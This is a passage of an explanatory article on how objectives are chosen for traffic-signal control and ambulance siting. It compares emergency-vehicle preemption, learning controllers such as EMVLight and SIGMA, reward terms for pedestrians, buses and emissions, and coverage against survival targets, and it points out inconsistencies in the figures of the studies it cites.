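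One common trip in the data covers 1.5 miles and six city junctions. Its average time fell from 8 minutes 38 seconds to 6 minutes 51 seconds, a drop of 107 seconds, or about 18 per junction. The regression would predict a drop of at most 42 seconds in total, so chance or something other than the lights probably also shortened those trips.

The Federal Highway Administration also cites older figures on signal preemption. In Denver, a 1978 evaluation at six junctions found that response times fell by 14% to 23%, or about 70 seconds. St. Paul, Minnesota, reported 71% fewer emergency-vehicle crashes in a 1977 study. The fire department in Plano, Texas, had seven crashes at signals from 1981 to 1983, and four in more than 20 years after it adopted preemption.

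Preemption very likely prevents some crashes, since it stops cross traffic before the ambulance arrives, but the crash studies don't establish how many. They compare a city's crashes before and after it installed the equipment, and a city may be most likely to buy it after an unusually bad run of crashes. Crashes would then fall somewhat even if the equipment did nothing. The CMF Clearinghouse's *Install emergency vehicle pre-emption systems*, an entry in a federal database of road-safety measures, lists a 70% reduction in crashes, but it gives no margin of error and marks the underlying study's quality as "Cannot Be Rated".

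Newer data come from Panasonic, which sells the technology. Its *Safer Streets, Smarter Signals* reports that between January and May 2025, ambulances and fire trucks in one western US state ran red lights 49% of the time without preemption and 24% with it. Even if the comparison is fair, crews with preemption still crossed a red light about one time in four.

Occasional preemptions seem to delay other drivers only slightly. The Federal Highway Administration cites research from Virginia in which the average preemption lasted 25 seconds and the side streets usually recovered within one signal cycle. The U.S. Department of Transportation says that the effects on traffic are not significant when a city implements preemption well. Poor coordination can cause much longer delays, and Su, Deng and Sun cite an estimate that it adds 18 to 32 seconds per cross-street vehicle for each preemption.

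### Where preemption fails

The most common gap is missing equipment. With the older design, an ambulance gets no priority if it lacks a transmitter or the junction lacks a receiver. A centralised system removes the need for dedicated hardware at each junction, and San José's cost about $8 million less than the hardware alternative would have. But it stops working at the boundary of the city's network, as the county signals show, unless the authorities on both sides coordinate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *US Simulation Study Explored the Benefits of a Novel Emergency Vehicle Preemption* (2025) lists high costs, complex maintenance, bad weather and physical obstructions among the problems that still limit such systems.

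Conflicting requests are harder to fix with money. If two ambulances approach on crossing roads, the signals can't give both a green light, and a rule that only gives emergency vehicles priority doesn't determine which ambulance goes first. Frequent requests also slow recovery. If a second fire engine arrives before the side-street queue caused by the first has cleared, the remaining queue carries over into the next interruption.

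Finally, preempting a single junction comes too late to clear traffic further along the route. The ambulance may get a green light and then join the back of a queue that the next junction should have started clearing a minute earlier. This is the problem that learning controllers address most directly.

### EMVLight

*EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate controller for each junction in a simulated network and updates the emergency vehicle's route as traffic changes. Every five seconds, each controller chooses one of eight *phases*, or sets of movements that get a green light together. Its inputs include the number of vehicles on each lane, the distance to the emergency vehicle, and the road that vehicle will take next.

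For ordinary traffic, the objective uses *pressure*, a measure of how unevenly vehicles fill the roads around a junction. The density of a lane is the number of vehicles on it divided by the number it can hold. The pressure of an incoming lane *l* is

*w*(*l*) = | density of *l* − Σ (average density of the lanes on each road that *l* leads to) |.

In Su and colleagues' example, a lane with room for five vehicles holds one, so its density is 0.2. The lane leads to two roads with average densities of 0.3 each, so its pressure is |0.2 − 0.3 − 0.3|, or 0.4. The junction's pressure, *P*, is the average pressure of its incoming lanes. Lower pressure generally means traffic has spread out more evenly, which tends to reduce congestion.

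The reward then depends on where the emergency vehicle is.

| Junction | Reward at each five-second step |
|---|---|
| The one the emergency vehicle is approaching | −1 |
| The next one on its route | −½ *P* − ½ × (average density of the road it is about to enter) |
| Any other | −*P* |

The penalty of −1 is the same whichever phase the controller picks, but it recurs at every step until the vehicle has passed, so the controller can reduce the total only by getting the vehicle through sooner. The second row makes the next junction clear the road ahead, which ordinary preemption doesn't do.

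This is still a weighted sum, not a priority rule. During training, each controller also counts the rewards of other junctions, with less weight on distant ones, so enough pressure elsewhere can outweigh an ambulance's progress. Su and colleagues averaged the pressure over lanes partly to keep it small relative to the penalty of 1. Averaging also caps the pressure at any one junction, whereas total vehicle delay has no cap.

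### How much EMVLight helped, and against what

Su and colleagues report up to 42.6% shorter travel times for emergency vehicles and up to 23.5% shorter average travel times for all vehicles. They had no earlier learning system for the same task to compare with, so they assembled ten alternatives. Each combined a rule that gives the emergency vehicle a series of green lights, a route that was either fixed or recalculated every 50 seconds, and one of five methods for controlling the other signals. Those methods ranged from fixed timing to CoLight, a learning controller for ordinary traffic.

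No single row of their results gives exactly 42.6% or 23.5%. The most demanding comparison is with whichever alternative did best on each measure:

| Simulated network | Reduction in emergency travel time | Reduction in average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, no spare road space | 8–14% | 3–8% |
| Artificial grid, some roads with spare space | 22–26% | 4–9% |
| Part of Manhattan | 42% | 9% |
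| Part of Hangzhou | 39% | 9% |

So emergency vehicles gained a lot without slowing other traffic on average. But conventional preemption with fixed timing raised average travel time on the artificial grid by 6% to 11% compared with the same traffic without an emergency vehicle.

The large gains appear only where the roads have spare space, such as a shoulder, and they depend on how the simulator treats that space. Su and colleagues assume that drivers pull over and open a clear lane whenever there is enough room, and that the emergency vehicle then travels at full speed. For example, if a two-lane road normally holds 40 vehicles and its shoulder has room for 8 more, clearing one lane leaves space for 28. A 29th vehicle would slow the ambulance to the speed of the queue. Much of what EMVLight learned was to keep roads below this threshold. Real drivers are less orderly than the simulated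 ones, so the benefit on a real street would depend on whether they cooperate in the same way.

The Hangzhou travel times for two of the alternatives are also exactly 100 seconds shorter in one part of the paper than in another. EMVLight's advantage over the better of the two is either 41% or 15%, depending on which figure is right. The paper also reports that EMVLight's vehicle covered 6.0 km in 194.5 seconds, an average of 111 km/h through city streets. EMVLight may well still be faster after a correction, but the percentage is hard to rely on.

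This problem affects the Hangzhou tests of the reward less, because they compare versions of the same system. When Su and colleagues gave the junction being approached the ordinary pressure reward, emergency travel time rose from 195 to 385 seconds. When they changed the next junction instead, it rose to 312 seconds. Average travel time for all vehicles increased by about a third in both cases. In this simulation, at least, clearing the emergency vehicle quickly also helped other traffic.

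Neither the inputs nor the reward includes pedestrians. The safety limit Su and colleagues describe is a minimum phase length, such as five seconds, which is too short for most people to cross a wide road.

### A target that dispatchers can set

EMVLight learns by trial and error, which would be dangerous with real ambulances, and its trade-off between ambulances and cars is fixed once training ends. Su, Deng and Sun try to solve both problems with a *decision transformer*, a neural network of the kind used in language models, trained to continue a sequence of situations and actions. It learns only from past records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The records were 5,000 simulated trips, of which 70% followed an expert policy and the rest included random or noisy actions.

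Each record also shows the total reward still to come. After training, a person specifies a target total, and the network generates the actions that went with such totals in the records. The reward at each step is

*r* = 1.0 × (metres the emergency vehicle advanced) − 0.01 × (vehicles queuing in the network) + 10 on arrival.

At these weights, one metre of progress is worth as much as clearing 100 queued vehicles for a step. In the main test network, a four-by-four grid, the roads hold about 2,100 vehicles. Even if all of them were queuing, the penalty for a single step would be 21, well below the 75 gained when an emergency vehicle travels at full speed.

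Over a whole trip, however, the steps count equally, so the progress term adds up to the length of the route whether the vehicle takes two minutes or ten. A fast trip scores better than a slow one only because queue penalties have less time to build up, and on empty roads the formula would barely reward speed. The paper reports totals from −1,500 to 100, which don't fit a route of 1,800 metres scored at one point per metre, so the experiments presumably scaled the terms differently. Rescaling wouldn't make the formula reward speed directly, but a penalty for each second of travel, like the one in EMVLight, would.

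The network imitates records instead of maximizing this reward directly, so it can still produce fast trips if the expert policy did. With the target set to 100, the emergency vehicle took 72.4 seconds and other vehicles lost 16.8 seconds each. With the target at −400, the trip took 138.2 seconds and other vehicles lost 5.4 seconds each. A dispatcher could therefore request an aggressive green corridor for a cardiac arrest and a gentler one for a less urgent call without retraining the network. A second version adds a budget for the delay to other traffic. The network has learned to match this budget, as it has the target, so the budget offers less protection than a hard constraint.

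Su, Deng and Sun report an average trip time of 88.6 seconds on the grid, 37.7% less than the 142.3 seconds for preemption with fixed timing. But they also calculate that a route of average length takes at least 120 seconds with no traffic and every light green. They suggest that varying route lengths explain the difference, but the average trip time can't be shorter than the minimum time for a route of average length. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the travel times are weak evidence of how well the system performs, even in simulation.

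The simulator also switches the lights instantly, with no yellow or all-red period, so it omits the wait for people to clear the junction, which is what makes real preemption slow. Su, Deng and Sun argue that this doesn't change which method performs best. They checked their simulator against SUMO, a more detailed one that Su and colleagues had used for EMVLight. The two simulators ranked four control methods in a similar order, but the comparison didn't include the decision transformer.

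### SIGMA and the weight on emergencies

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use a language model to turn a written instruction into an input for the signal controller. If an operator types that an ambulance is coming from the north and turning east, the language model returns a list of 16 digits, each 0 or 1, for the 16 pairs of entry and exit roads, and marks north to east with a 1. If the operator gives only the entry road, it marks all the movements from that road. A separate learning controller for the junction chooses the lights, using the list as one of its inputs.

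The controller's reward combines penalties for emergencies, waiting times, queues, abrupt changes of phase, and departures from the expected order of phases. The emergency penalty is the squared difference between the movements that have a green light and the movements on the list. For a definite choice of phase, this is the number of mismatches. Each phase opens four movements, so a phase that includes the ambulance's movement has three mismatches, and one that doesn't has five. Letting the ambulance through therefore raises the reward by twice the penalty's weight. With no emergency, every phase has four mismatches, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice.

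Payra and colleagues tested the effects of removing the emergency term and of changing the weights. Waiting times below are in seconds, and the last column shows the average of the longest wait on each of the four approaches.

| Weights in the reward | Emergency vehicles | All vehicles | Longest waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.5 | 77.5 | 133.3 |
| Emergency term removed | 72.4 | 75.1 | 131.2 |
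| All five terms equal | 72.5 | 71.9 | 176.2 |
| Emphasis on emergencies | 18.2 | 79.2 | 135.4 |
| Emphasis on emergencies and queues | 24.1 | 74.0 | 127.8 |
| Emphasis on emergencies and fairness | 19.9 | 75.9 | 121.5 |
| Emphasis on queues | 74.4 | 73.2 | 142.4 |
| Emphasis on fairness | 71.3 | 74.2 | 117.3 |
| Emphasis on stable phases | 82.2 | 82.6 | 148.7 |

Omitting the emergency term made emergency vehicles wait about as long as everyone else and saved the average vehicle only 2.4 seconds. This is the clearest example in these papers of the harm that omitting a factor can do and how small the trade-off for including it can be.

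The row with equal weights is more surprising because the reward includes the emergency term, yet emergency vehicles waited as long as they did without it. The standard reward gives this term 2.0 of a total weight of 5.0. Equal weighting cuts it to 1.0 and changes the other weights too, which was enough to remove the whole benefit. A designer who checked only that the objective included an emergency term would have missed this fault, which Pan and colleagues would call a wrong weight.

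Emergency waits in the table are either between 18 and 24 seconds or above 71. This could be because the controller mostly either lets the ambulance through or doesn't, with a break-even weight somewhere between the two groups, but nine settings are too few to be sure. The standard weights do not appear to be the best available, since the setting that emphasizes emergencies and fairness had shorter waits in all three columns.

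The comparison with other controllers is less informative. Emergency vehicles waited 91.2 seconds with fixed timing and 87.4 seconds with a controller that responds to vehicle detectors, but neither can favour an emergency vehicle. A simpler learning controller with the same inputs and a similar reward cut the wait to 29.6 seconds, so SIGMA's own design accounts for only about 6 seconds of the improvement. The rest seems to come from learning with emergencies in the inputs and the reward.

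Payra and colleagues did not compare SIGMA with ordinary preemption, the system a city would be replacing. The Federal Highway Administration cites a presentation in which preemption reduced the average delay per junction from 7 seconds to 1. Those figures come from real junctions with different traffic, so they aren't directly comparable with SIGMA's 23.5 seconds. But SIGMA chooses a phase only every 30 seconds, so an ambulance that arrives just after the wrong choice could wait longer than the 25 seconds an average preemption lasts.

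Payra and colleagues tested SIGMA on four Kolkata junctions rebuilt in a simulator, using traffic counts from the city. They switched off the emergency part for that test so that the comparison with conventional controllers would be fair. All of the emergency results come from artificial traffic at a single junction.

The information can also be lost if the language model fails or times out, because SIGMA then sets the list to zeros and goes on managing ordinary traffic. Payra and colleagues present this as graceful degradation, which it is for most drivers, but it leaves the junction with no record of the ambulance's emergency. A city could avoid this by keeping conventional preemption as the backup or, as the design allows, by having simple rules fill in the list.

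### Should every emergency vehicle count alike?

EMVLight penalizes the controller by the same −1 per step for every emergency vehicle. The simulations contain one such vehicle at a time, and Su and colleagues leave the case of two at the same junction for later technical and ethical discussion. SIGMA's artificial emergencies include a vehicle type, but the list of ones and zeros records only where the vehicle is going, so the controller cannot distinguish an ambulance with a dying patient from a police car on a minor call.

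SIGMA's formula can't prioritize the more urgent case when two ambulances need conflicting phases, because its input doesn't record urgency. If the list marks both ambulances, a phase that serves either one has four mismatches. The emergency term is therefore tied, and the other four terms determine the choice. The ambulance with more cars queuing around it might go first, even if the other is carrying a sicker patient.

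Much of the missing information already exists in the dispatch centre. The Federal Highway Administration notes that a traffic control centre linked to the dispatch computer can detect when dispatchers assign a vehicle to a high-priority call. The dispatch computer could send the call's category along with the vehicle's position, and the signal controller could rank requests by category. Within a category, the controller could first serve the vehicle that can clear the junction sooner. Su, Deng and Sun note that a standard message format for connected vehicles already includes requests for both preemption and priority, so a vehicle on a life-threatening call could request preemption and one on a less urgent call could request priority.

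The link would also let the centre withdraw requests. Of the 161,353 fire-vehicle trips in the San José data, 53,931 were cancelled, often because another crew had arrived first and needed no help. Gehami doesn't report how many of these trips had used preemption. Any that did would have stopped cross traffic for a vehicle that turned out not to be needed. A signal with no connection to the dispatch centre would keep turning green until the crew switched off its transmitter.

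There is a good case for treating emergency vehicles alike most of the time. Dispatchers assign a category from a phone call and sometimes get it wrong. A needless green light delays side-street traffic by perhaps 25 seconds, while a missing one can delay treatment for a patient whose chance of survival is falling by the minute. When only one vehicle is approaching and requests for a green light are rare, downgrading it saves other drivers little time and could endanger a patient. Urgency matters far more when two requests conflict, or when requests come so often that side-street queues can't clear between them.

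## Pedestrians, bus passengers and side streets in signal timing

Cities can interrupt normal signal timing for an ambulance, but everyone else depends on the normal timing. Most learning controllers' objectives count only vehicles. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on controllers that coordinate several junctions and found only two whose reward included pedestrians. About a dozen rewarded only short vehicle queues. Zhang and colleagues write that SCATS, an adaptive system already used in many cities, also mainly addresses vehicle traffic and often needs extra work to accommodate pedestrians or cyclists.

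All the results below come from simulation.

### What the usual objectives count

| Objective | What it counts | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay | Seconds each vehicle loses | Pedestrians, and the number of people in each vehicle |
| Queue length | Vehicles standing at the junction | The same, plus how long each has stood there |
| Throughput | Vehicles that get through | The same, plus anyone still waiting |
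| Pressure | Imbalance in traffic density between the roads into and out of the junction | The same, plus how long a few cars on a quiet road have waited |

Traffic controllers with the same throughput can cause very different delays. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated 24 hours at a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, using traffic counts from sensors under the road. A fixed-time controller, a controller that responds to queues and a learning controller each served about 36,225 vehicles, but the average delay per vehicle was 51, 42 and 27 seconds respectively. Nearly every car gets through eventually over a whole day, so throughput barely distinguishes a good controller from a bad one.

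### A bus against ten cars

Suppose a bus with 40 passengers waits on one road and ten cars, each with only a driver, wait on the other. The controller can release one road now, and the other must wait another 20 seconds. Holding the bus adds 20 vehicle-seconds of delay and holding the cars adds 200, so a controller that minimizes vehicle delay holds the bus. A controller that minimizes person delay releases the bus, because holding it would add 820 person-seconds, including the driver's, and holding the cars would add 200. With only five passengers aboard, this controller would hold the bus, because it would delay six people instead of ten.

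Zhang and colleagues built a signal controller whose reward at each step is minus the number of people delayed, counting everyone in a vehicle moving at less than 5 km/h and every pedestrian waiting to cross. They tested it in a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, under seven traffic scenarios, and report that it delayed fewer travellers than the methods they compared it with. It was likely to have some advantage over methods designed for vehicles, because it had been trained to reduce that number.

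Counting people requires estimating how many are in each vehicle. It is simpler to give every bus the same extra weight. In *Sustainable Mobility Through Intelligent Traffic Signals*, Idris and Cabri (2025) penalize their controller 5 points for each stopped vehicle and 15 for each stopped bus or emergency vehicle. The paper is ambiguous about whether a bus also incurs the ordinary 5 points, so a bus counts as either three or four cars. In the example, holding the bus would add at most 20 points per step and holding the cars would add 50, so this controller would hold the bus and its 40 passengers to let the ten drivers through. It would also hold an ambulance in the bus's place, because the two have the same weight.

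At a simulated junction, adding this priority reduced the average wait from 8.8 to 6.5 seconds; under fixed timing, the average was 43.6 seconds. But the average covers all vehicles, and Idris and Cabri give no separate figure for buses, so the result doesn't show that bus passengers gained anything. The version with priority also received a bonus when the queue was empty, which may account for some of the improvement.

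Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, weight vehicles by mass instead. Their reward is the average of each vehicle's mass times its speed, with a bus at 12,000 kg and a car at 1,500 kg. A moving bus therefore counts as eight cars at the same speed, whether it is full or empty, so the bus with 40 people on board would still count for less than the ten cars. A truck with one person in it counts as more than five cars. Mass suits their aim of saving fuel, but it's a poor proxy for passengers.

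### A lone car on a side street

Counting people doesn't help a lone driver on a side street. Suppose a main road has a steady queue of 12 cars, with one car joining and one leaving every two seconds. Serving the side street stops the main road for 10 seconds, including the time to change the lights. The lone car gets through, but five more cars join the main-road queue, so the total number waiting rises from 13 to 17. The main road only just keeps up with arrivals, so its queue stays five cars longer. A controller that minimizes total queue length will therefore never serve the side street, however long its driver has waited, a problem engineers call *starvation*.

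Now suppose the penalty is the sum of the squares of everyone's waiting times so far. The 12 main-road cars have waited 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 24 seconds, and their squares add up to 2,600. After a 10-second interruption, 17 cars have waited between 2 and 34 seconds, and the total is 7,140. The interruption adds 4,540, so it becomes worthwhile once the lone driver's wait would otherwise pass about 67 seconds, since 67.4² is about 4,540. If the waits are added up without squaring, the driver gets through only after 150 seconds.

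The squared penalty guarantees that the side street gets a turn, but not within any fixed time. After the first interruption the main-road queue is 17 cars long, so the next lone driver waits about 90 seconds. A limit on how long any light can stay green would cap the wait regardless of the queue. Alsaqabi's controller must run four phases in a fixed order, each with 15 to 60 seconds of green and 3 seconds of yellow, so a driver who just misses a green light waits at most 192 seconds for the next one. These limits need no weight, but they give the side street at least 15 seconds of green in every cycle even when nobody is there.

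### The same streets with different rewards

Koohy, Stein and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, compared 11 reward functions on a simulated road network in Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic calibrated to real demand. Each junction had its own learning controller. The researchers also ran a version of MOVA, a commercial system common in the UK that adapts to traffic but does not learn. They repeated every test 20 times, first with normal traffic and then with about 50% more. These are some of the mean waiting times per vehicle, in seconds:

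| What the reward was based on | Normal traffic | Heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Total waiting time, scaled by the longest wait | 29 | 174 |
| Total waiting time | 34 | 186 |
| Longest wait × queue length | 41 | 118 |
| Queue length | 67 | 320 |
| MOVA (no learning) | 163 | 220 |
| Pressure | 275 | 652 |
| Average speed | 1,282 | 1,380 |

Rewards that included waiting time mostly did better than those based on queue length alone, especially in heavier traffic. Koohy and colleagues think this is because a controller that counts only queues favours the direction with the most traffic and leaves drivers on crossing roads waiting. That fits the side-street example, where multiplying the longest wait by the queue would get the lone driver through after about 44 seconds. But their figures are averages over all vehicles, so they don't show directly that side streets benefited.

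The longest-wait reward's lead in heavier traffic is also uncertain. Its median wait was almost the same as for the reward that did best in normal traffic, about 90 seconds, so the gap between the means comes from a few very bad runs. MOVA was slower in heavier traffic but much more consistent, with half of its runs between 214 and 228 seconds.

Mundane and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking at a single simulated junction. Their controller trained on waiting time produced an average wait of 320 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for one trained on queue length. Their own reward, which was average speed when they gave all vehicles the same mass, produced a wait of 17 seconds. Koohy and colleagues note that average speed had also done well in an earlier single-junction study. They suspect that it fails in a network because each junction's traffic depends on neighbouring controllers that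 are still learning. The failure of the waiting-time reward at the single junction is harder to explain, and with only three training runs, it may be due more to the training than to waiting time as an objective.

The same waiting-time controller had the shortest average travel time of the six that Mundane and colleagues tested, at 22.6 seconds. A trip can't take less time than the vehicle spent waiting, so the travel-time and waiting-time averages probably cover different vehicles. Only 381 vehicles got through, compared with 654 under the queue reward, and the travel-time average presumably leaves out those that were still stuck. Koohy and colleagues warn that SUMO, the simulator used in both studies, omits unfinished trips from its output, which can make a bad controller look better than it is. A driver who is left waiting can therefore be missing from both the objective and the evaluation.

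### Carbon dioxide as a reward

Rewarding a signal controller for lower emissions is not always the best way to achieve them. In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) at the University of Potsdam compared rewards on a simulated junction of two roads. The controller trained on CO₂ stopped improving after its first simulated hour. One trained on average speed ended up with lower emissions, even though its reward didn't include them.

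Schumacher and colleagues explain such failures with two properties. A reward is *expressive* if it rises when emissions fall, and *informative* if a controller trained on it gets close to the best achievable score. The CO₂ reward was perfectly expressive but not informative. Emissions depend on many things besides the lights, so the reward gives the controller little guidance about which of its choices helped. A quantity that is right for judging a controller may therefore not work well for training it. But this result comes from one learning method and about 30 simulated hours of training, so a different method or more training might do better.

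They also rewarded controllers for less braking. On its own, this reward didn't reduce emissions, and higher scores on it went with higher emissions, perhaps because cars standing in a queue don't brake. Queue length alone gave mediocre results, but an equal mix of braking and queue length produced the lowest emissions of all the rewards compared. Mixing queue length with speed worked only when the weight on queue length was at or near zero.

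Mundane and colleagues reward movement, which avoids the need to measure emissions. With identical vehicles, their controller emitted 14.3 kg of CO₂ per run, compared with 16.2 kg for the next best. In mixed traffic with buses, trucks and motorcycles, the figures were 12.5 and 12.8 kg, with standard deviations above 5 kg, so that test doesn't show which controller emits less. Idris and Cabri report an 85% reduction compared with fixed timing, but their baseline is 2.65 million kg of CO₂ at a single junction. That would take over a million litres of petrol, so the units must be wrong, though the percentage could still be right.

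### Pedestrians waiting to cross

The sensors under Kuwait's roads count vehicles, so a controller that relies on them cannot detect pedestrians waiting to cross. A push button shows that someone wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting or whether they have already given up. Cameras can count people but may miss some in the dark or behind a parked van. Zhang and colleagues suggest Bluetooth scanners, which would miss anyone without a suitable device, including many young children.

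In *DeCoR*, Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated pedestrian traffic on a US university campus from 30 days of Wi-Fi logs. The logs contained 88,409 devices, while the campus has a little over 34,000 occupants, so the device count is not a count of people. The researchers give their simulated controller exact information about who is waiting within 5 metres of each crossing, but acknowledge that real sensors would provide noisy and incomplete data.

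The campus corridor is 750 metres long and carries 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour. The reward has separate terms for pedestrians and vehicles, at the main junction and at the crossings between junctions. Each term multiplies the longest wait by the number waiting, and the penalty grows exponentially with the result. Compared with the same terms without the exponential, this cut the longest wait by 32% for vehicles and 18% for pedestrians. The average waits, in seconds, were:

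| Control of the crossings | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signals | 5.95 | 28.4 |
| No signals, pedestrians have right of way | 1.46 | 30.4 |
| Learning controller | 1.26 | 9.9 |

Pedestrians and vehicles both gained, probably because fixed-time signals often stop one group when nobody in the other is there. This is encouraging, but the corridor has eleven pedestrians for every vehicle, and on a busy main road the two groups would compete for signal time much more often.

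The system also chose where to put the crossings, replacing the existing seven with four. The average time to reach one fell from 89.8 to 73.2 seconds, a reduction of 18%. The paper reports 23% because it divides the saving by the new time. The objective for this stage combines average walking time with a penalty for each crossing. Three of the old crossings each served only 2% to 5% of pedestrians, so the average could fall even if those people had to walk further.

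An earlier controller in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cut pedestrian waits, from 5.9 seconds with ordinary signals to 2.1 seconds. Its reward did not account for how often the lights changed, and it changed them more than five times as often as the fixed-time controller.

Frequent signal changes suit people who walk quickly, but they can leave slow walkers too little time to cross. The pedestrian in the preemption example needed 12.5 seconds to cross 15 metres. A person who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs 18.75 seconds, and after 12.5 seconds has covered only 10 metres and is still in the road. A reward based on waiting time does not measure this difference, because the wait ends when the person steps off the kerb. It may even favour shorter crossing times, since these let the lights change sooner for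 everyone else. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, people cross during the green for parallel traffic, which can last as little as 10 seconds, enough for the slower walker to cover only 8 metres.

The minimum crossing time in ordinary preemption protects only people who walk at least as fast as the engineers assumed. To protect slower walkers, a hard constraint is better than another term in the reward. The controller can guarantee them enough time to cross, or use a sensor to hold the cars until the crossing is clear.

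People are also more tempted to cross on red after a long wait. Poudel and colleagues don't model this, and they acknowledge that their results don't measure injury risk. They report no conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles, but this is weak evidence of safety because no simulated pedestrian disobeys a signal. On a real street, a two-minute wait might lead someone to step out in front of a car, so an objective that counts only lost time probably penalizes long waits too little. Setting a better penalty would require observing how people behave at real crossings.

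### Whether more terms make control less predictable

A traffic engineer might reasonably object to adding all these factors, because every new term needs a weight and a controller with six terms is harder to understand than one that keeps queues short. The Potsdam results support this objection, since an engineer could not have predicted which pairs would work by looking at queue length, braking and speed separately. SIGMA, the controller that takes written instructions about ambulances, gave emergency vehicles no benefit when all five of its terms had equal weights.

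Simple objectives were also unpredictable. Average speed and total waiting time are single-term objectives, and each did well in one study and very badly in another. Alsaqabi's reward has three terms, for throughput, queues and waiting. Removing the waiting term raised average delay by 10%, removing the queue term raised it by 17.5%, and removing both raised it by 175%, to 77 seconds, which is worse than fixed timing.

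These terms largely rise and fall together, since a junction with short queues usually has short waits, so their exact weights may matter less. But when a pedestrian and a driver need the same few seconds, shortening one's wait lengthens the other's, and the weights determine who goes first. The effect of equal weights also depends on the units. All three of Alsaqabi's weights are 0.3, but the formula first divides waiting time by 10, so one queued car counts as much as ten seconds of waiting.

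A signal-timing objective can include some of the people it leaves out without adding a weight for each group. Zhang and colleagues count drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians in a single unit, the delayed person. An engineer who objects to counting a pedestrian in the rain the same as a driver in a warm car can change the weights, but must then specify how many drivers one pedestrian counts as. Counting people equally still lets a full bus outweigh a lone pedestrian every time, so the pedestrian also needs a limit on how long the light can stay red.

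## Ambulance dispatch: response-time targets and survival

Signal preemption can shorten an ambulance's drive, but a patient's wait also depends on where the ambulance was parked and which call the dispatcher sent it to. Ambulance services often base both decisions on *coverage*, the share of calls they reach within a fixed time. With an eight-minute target, this measure counts an arrival at 7 minutes 59 seconds as a full success but treats one two seconds later the same as no arrival at all.

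Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, propose planning for the number of survivors instead of for a response-time target. They support this with calculations on data from one Canadian city. England later replaced its own eight-minute target in every ambulance service, which provides evidence from real deployment about the effects of such a target and of changing it.

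### Counting arrivals or counting survivors

A planner choosing sites for ambulance stations can write the coverage objective as

calls covered = Σ *d*ᵢ × (1 if *t*ᵢ ≤ 8, otherwise 0),

where *d*ᵢ is the number of calls from neighbourhood *i* and *t*ᵢ is the response time in minutes from the nearest station. Erkut and colleagues replace the part in brackets with a *survival function*, the patient's chance of surviving a response time of *t*ᵢ:

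expected survivors = Σ *d*ᵢ × *s*(*t*ᵢ).

They review four such functions, all for cardiac arrest outside hospital, in which the heart stops pumping blood. One of them, which De Maio and colleagues estimated from records in Ontario, depends on response time alone:

*s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262*t*)).

Survival here means leaving hospital alive. The function gives a 34% chance of survival if help arrives instantly, 19% after 3 minutes, 6% after 8 and 4% after 10. The first minute of delay lowers the chance by between five and six percentage points, compared with just over one for the minute after the eight-minute limit.

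In an invented example, plan A reaches two cardiac-arrest patients after 7 minutes 50 seconds each, and plan B reaches one after 3 minutes and the other after 9. With an eight-minute target, plan A scores 100% and plan B scores 50%. But each patient has a 6.1% chance of survival under plan A, while the chances under plan B are 18.8% and 4.6%. Those average 11.7%, so plan B would save nearly twice as many people on average.

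Choosing the plan with the lowest average response time would give the right answer here, since plan B's average is 6 minutes. But a plan that reached both patients in 5 minutes 30 seconds would have a lower average than plan B and also a lower survival rate, 10.7%. Survival drops fastest in the early minutes, so shortening a fast response can raise overall survival even if it delays a slow response by more.

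Maximizing survival can therefore also treat people very unequally. Erkut and colleagues imagine two places 18 minutes apart, one with ten calls and the other with one. Under a nine-minute target, the best site for a single station is halfway between them, where it covers all eleven calls. By the Ontario function, about 0.5 patients would survive with the station there, and about 3.4 with it in the busier place. But moving it to the busier place would cut the lone patient's chance of survival from 4.6% to 0.5%. Many North American services already accept some of this inequality, with common targets of 9 minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness.

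### The Edmonton comparison

Erkut and colleagues tested the objectives on data from Edmonton, with 180 places that generate calls and 16 possible station sites. For this test, they replaced the Ontario function with a curve they derived from research by Valenzuela and colleagues in Tucson and in King County, Washington, on patients whose heart rhythm a defibrillator could correct. For every number of stations from 1 to 16, they found the best sites under each objective and estimated how many patients would survive.

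Planning for coverage produced up to 7.7% fewer survivors than planning for survival, and planning for the shortest average response produced up to 23.5% fewer. Coverage was also a poor guide to how many stations to build. Placing stations at the best nine sites for coverage saved fewer people than using the best eight, which can happen when a plan gains coverage by reaching outlying areas just within the target time. Thirteen stations covered every call, so a fourteenth would not have increased coverage, although it would still have saved lives.

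These results assume that every trip takes exactly its expected time and that an ambulance is always free. Under more realistic assumptions, most of the advantage disappeared. When travel times varied at random, planning for survival gave only 0.9% more survivors on average, and in half the cases it made no difference. When ambulances could also be busy, planning for survival did better in 43 of 126 cases, worse in 32 and the same in 51. It could do worse because the search method doesn't always find the best plan. When travel times vary, a station further away is less likely to meet the target on any given trip, so expected coverage falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. A coverage target therefore seems to do most harm when planners treat travel times as certain.

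The estimated numbers of survivors are also too high, because Erkut and colleagues apply the cardiac-arrest curve to every urgent call. In Calgary in 2004, chest pain, heart problems and cardiac arrest together made up only 17.4% of top-priority calls. Erkut and colleagues argue that speed also matters for most of the other calls, such as breathing problems and traffic accidents. They got the same station sites with two curves, one half as high as the other, but halving every chance of survival can't change which plan is best. The test is therefore weak evidence about conditions whose curves have a different shape.

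### Patients whose hearts have not stopped

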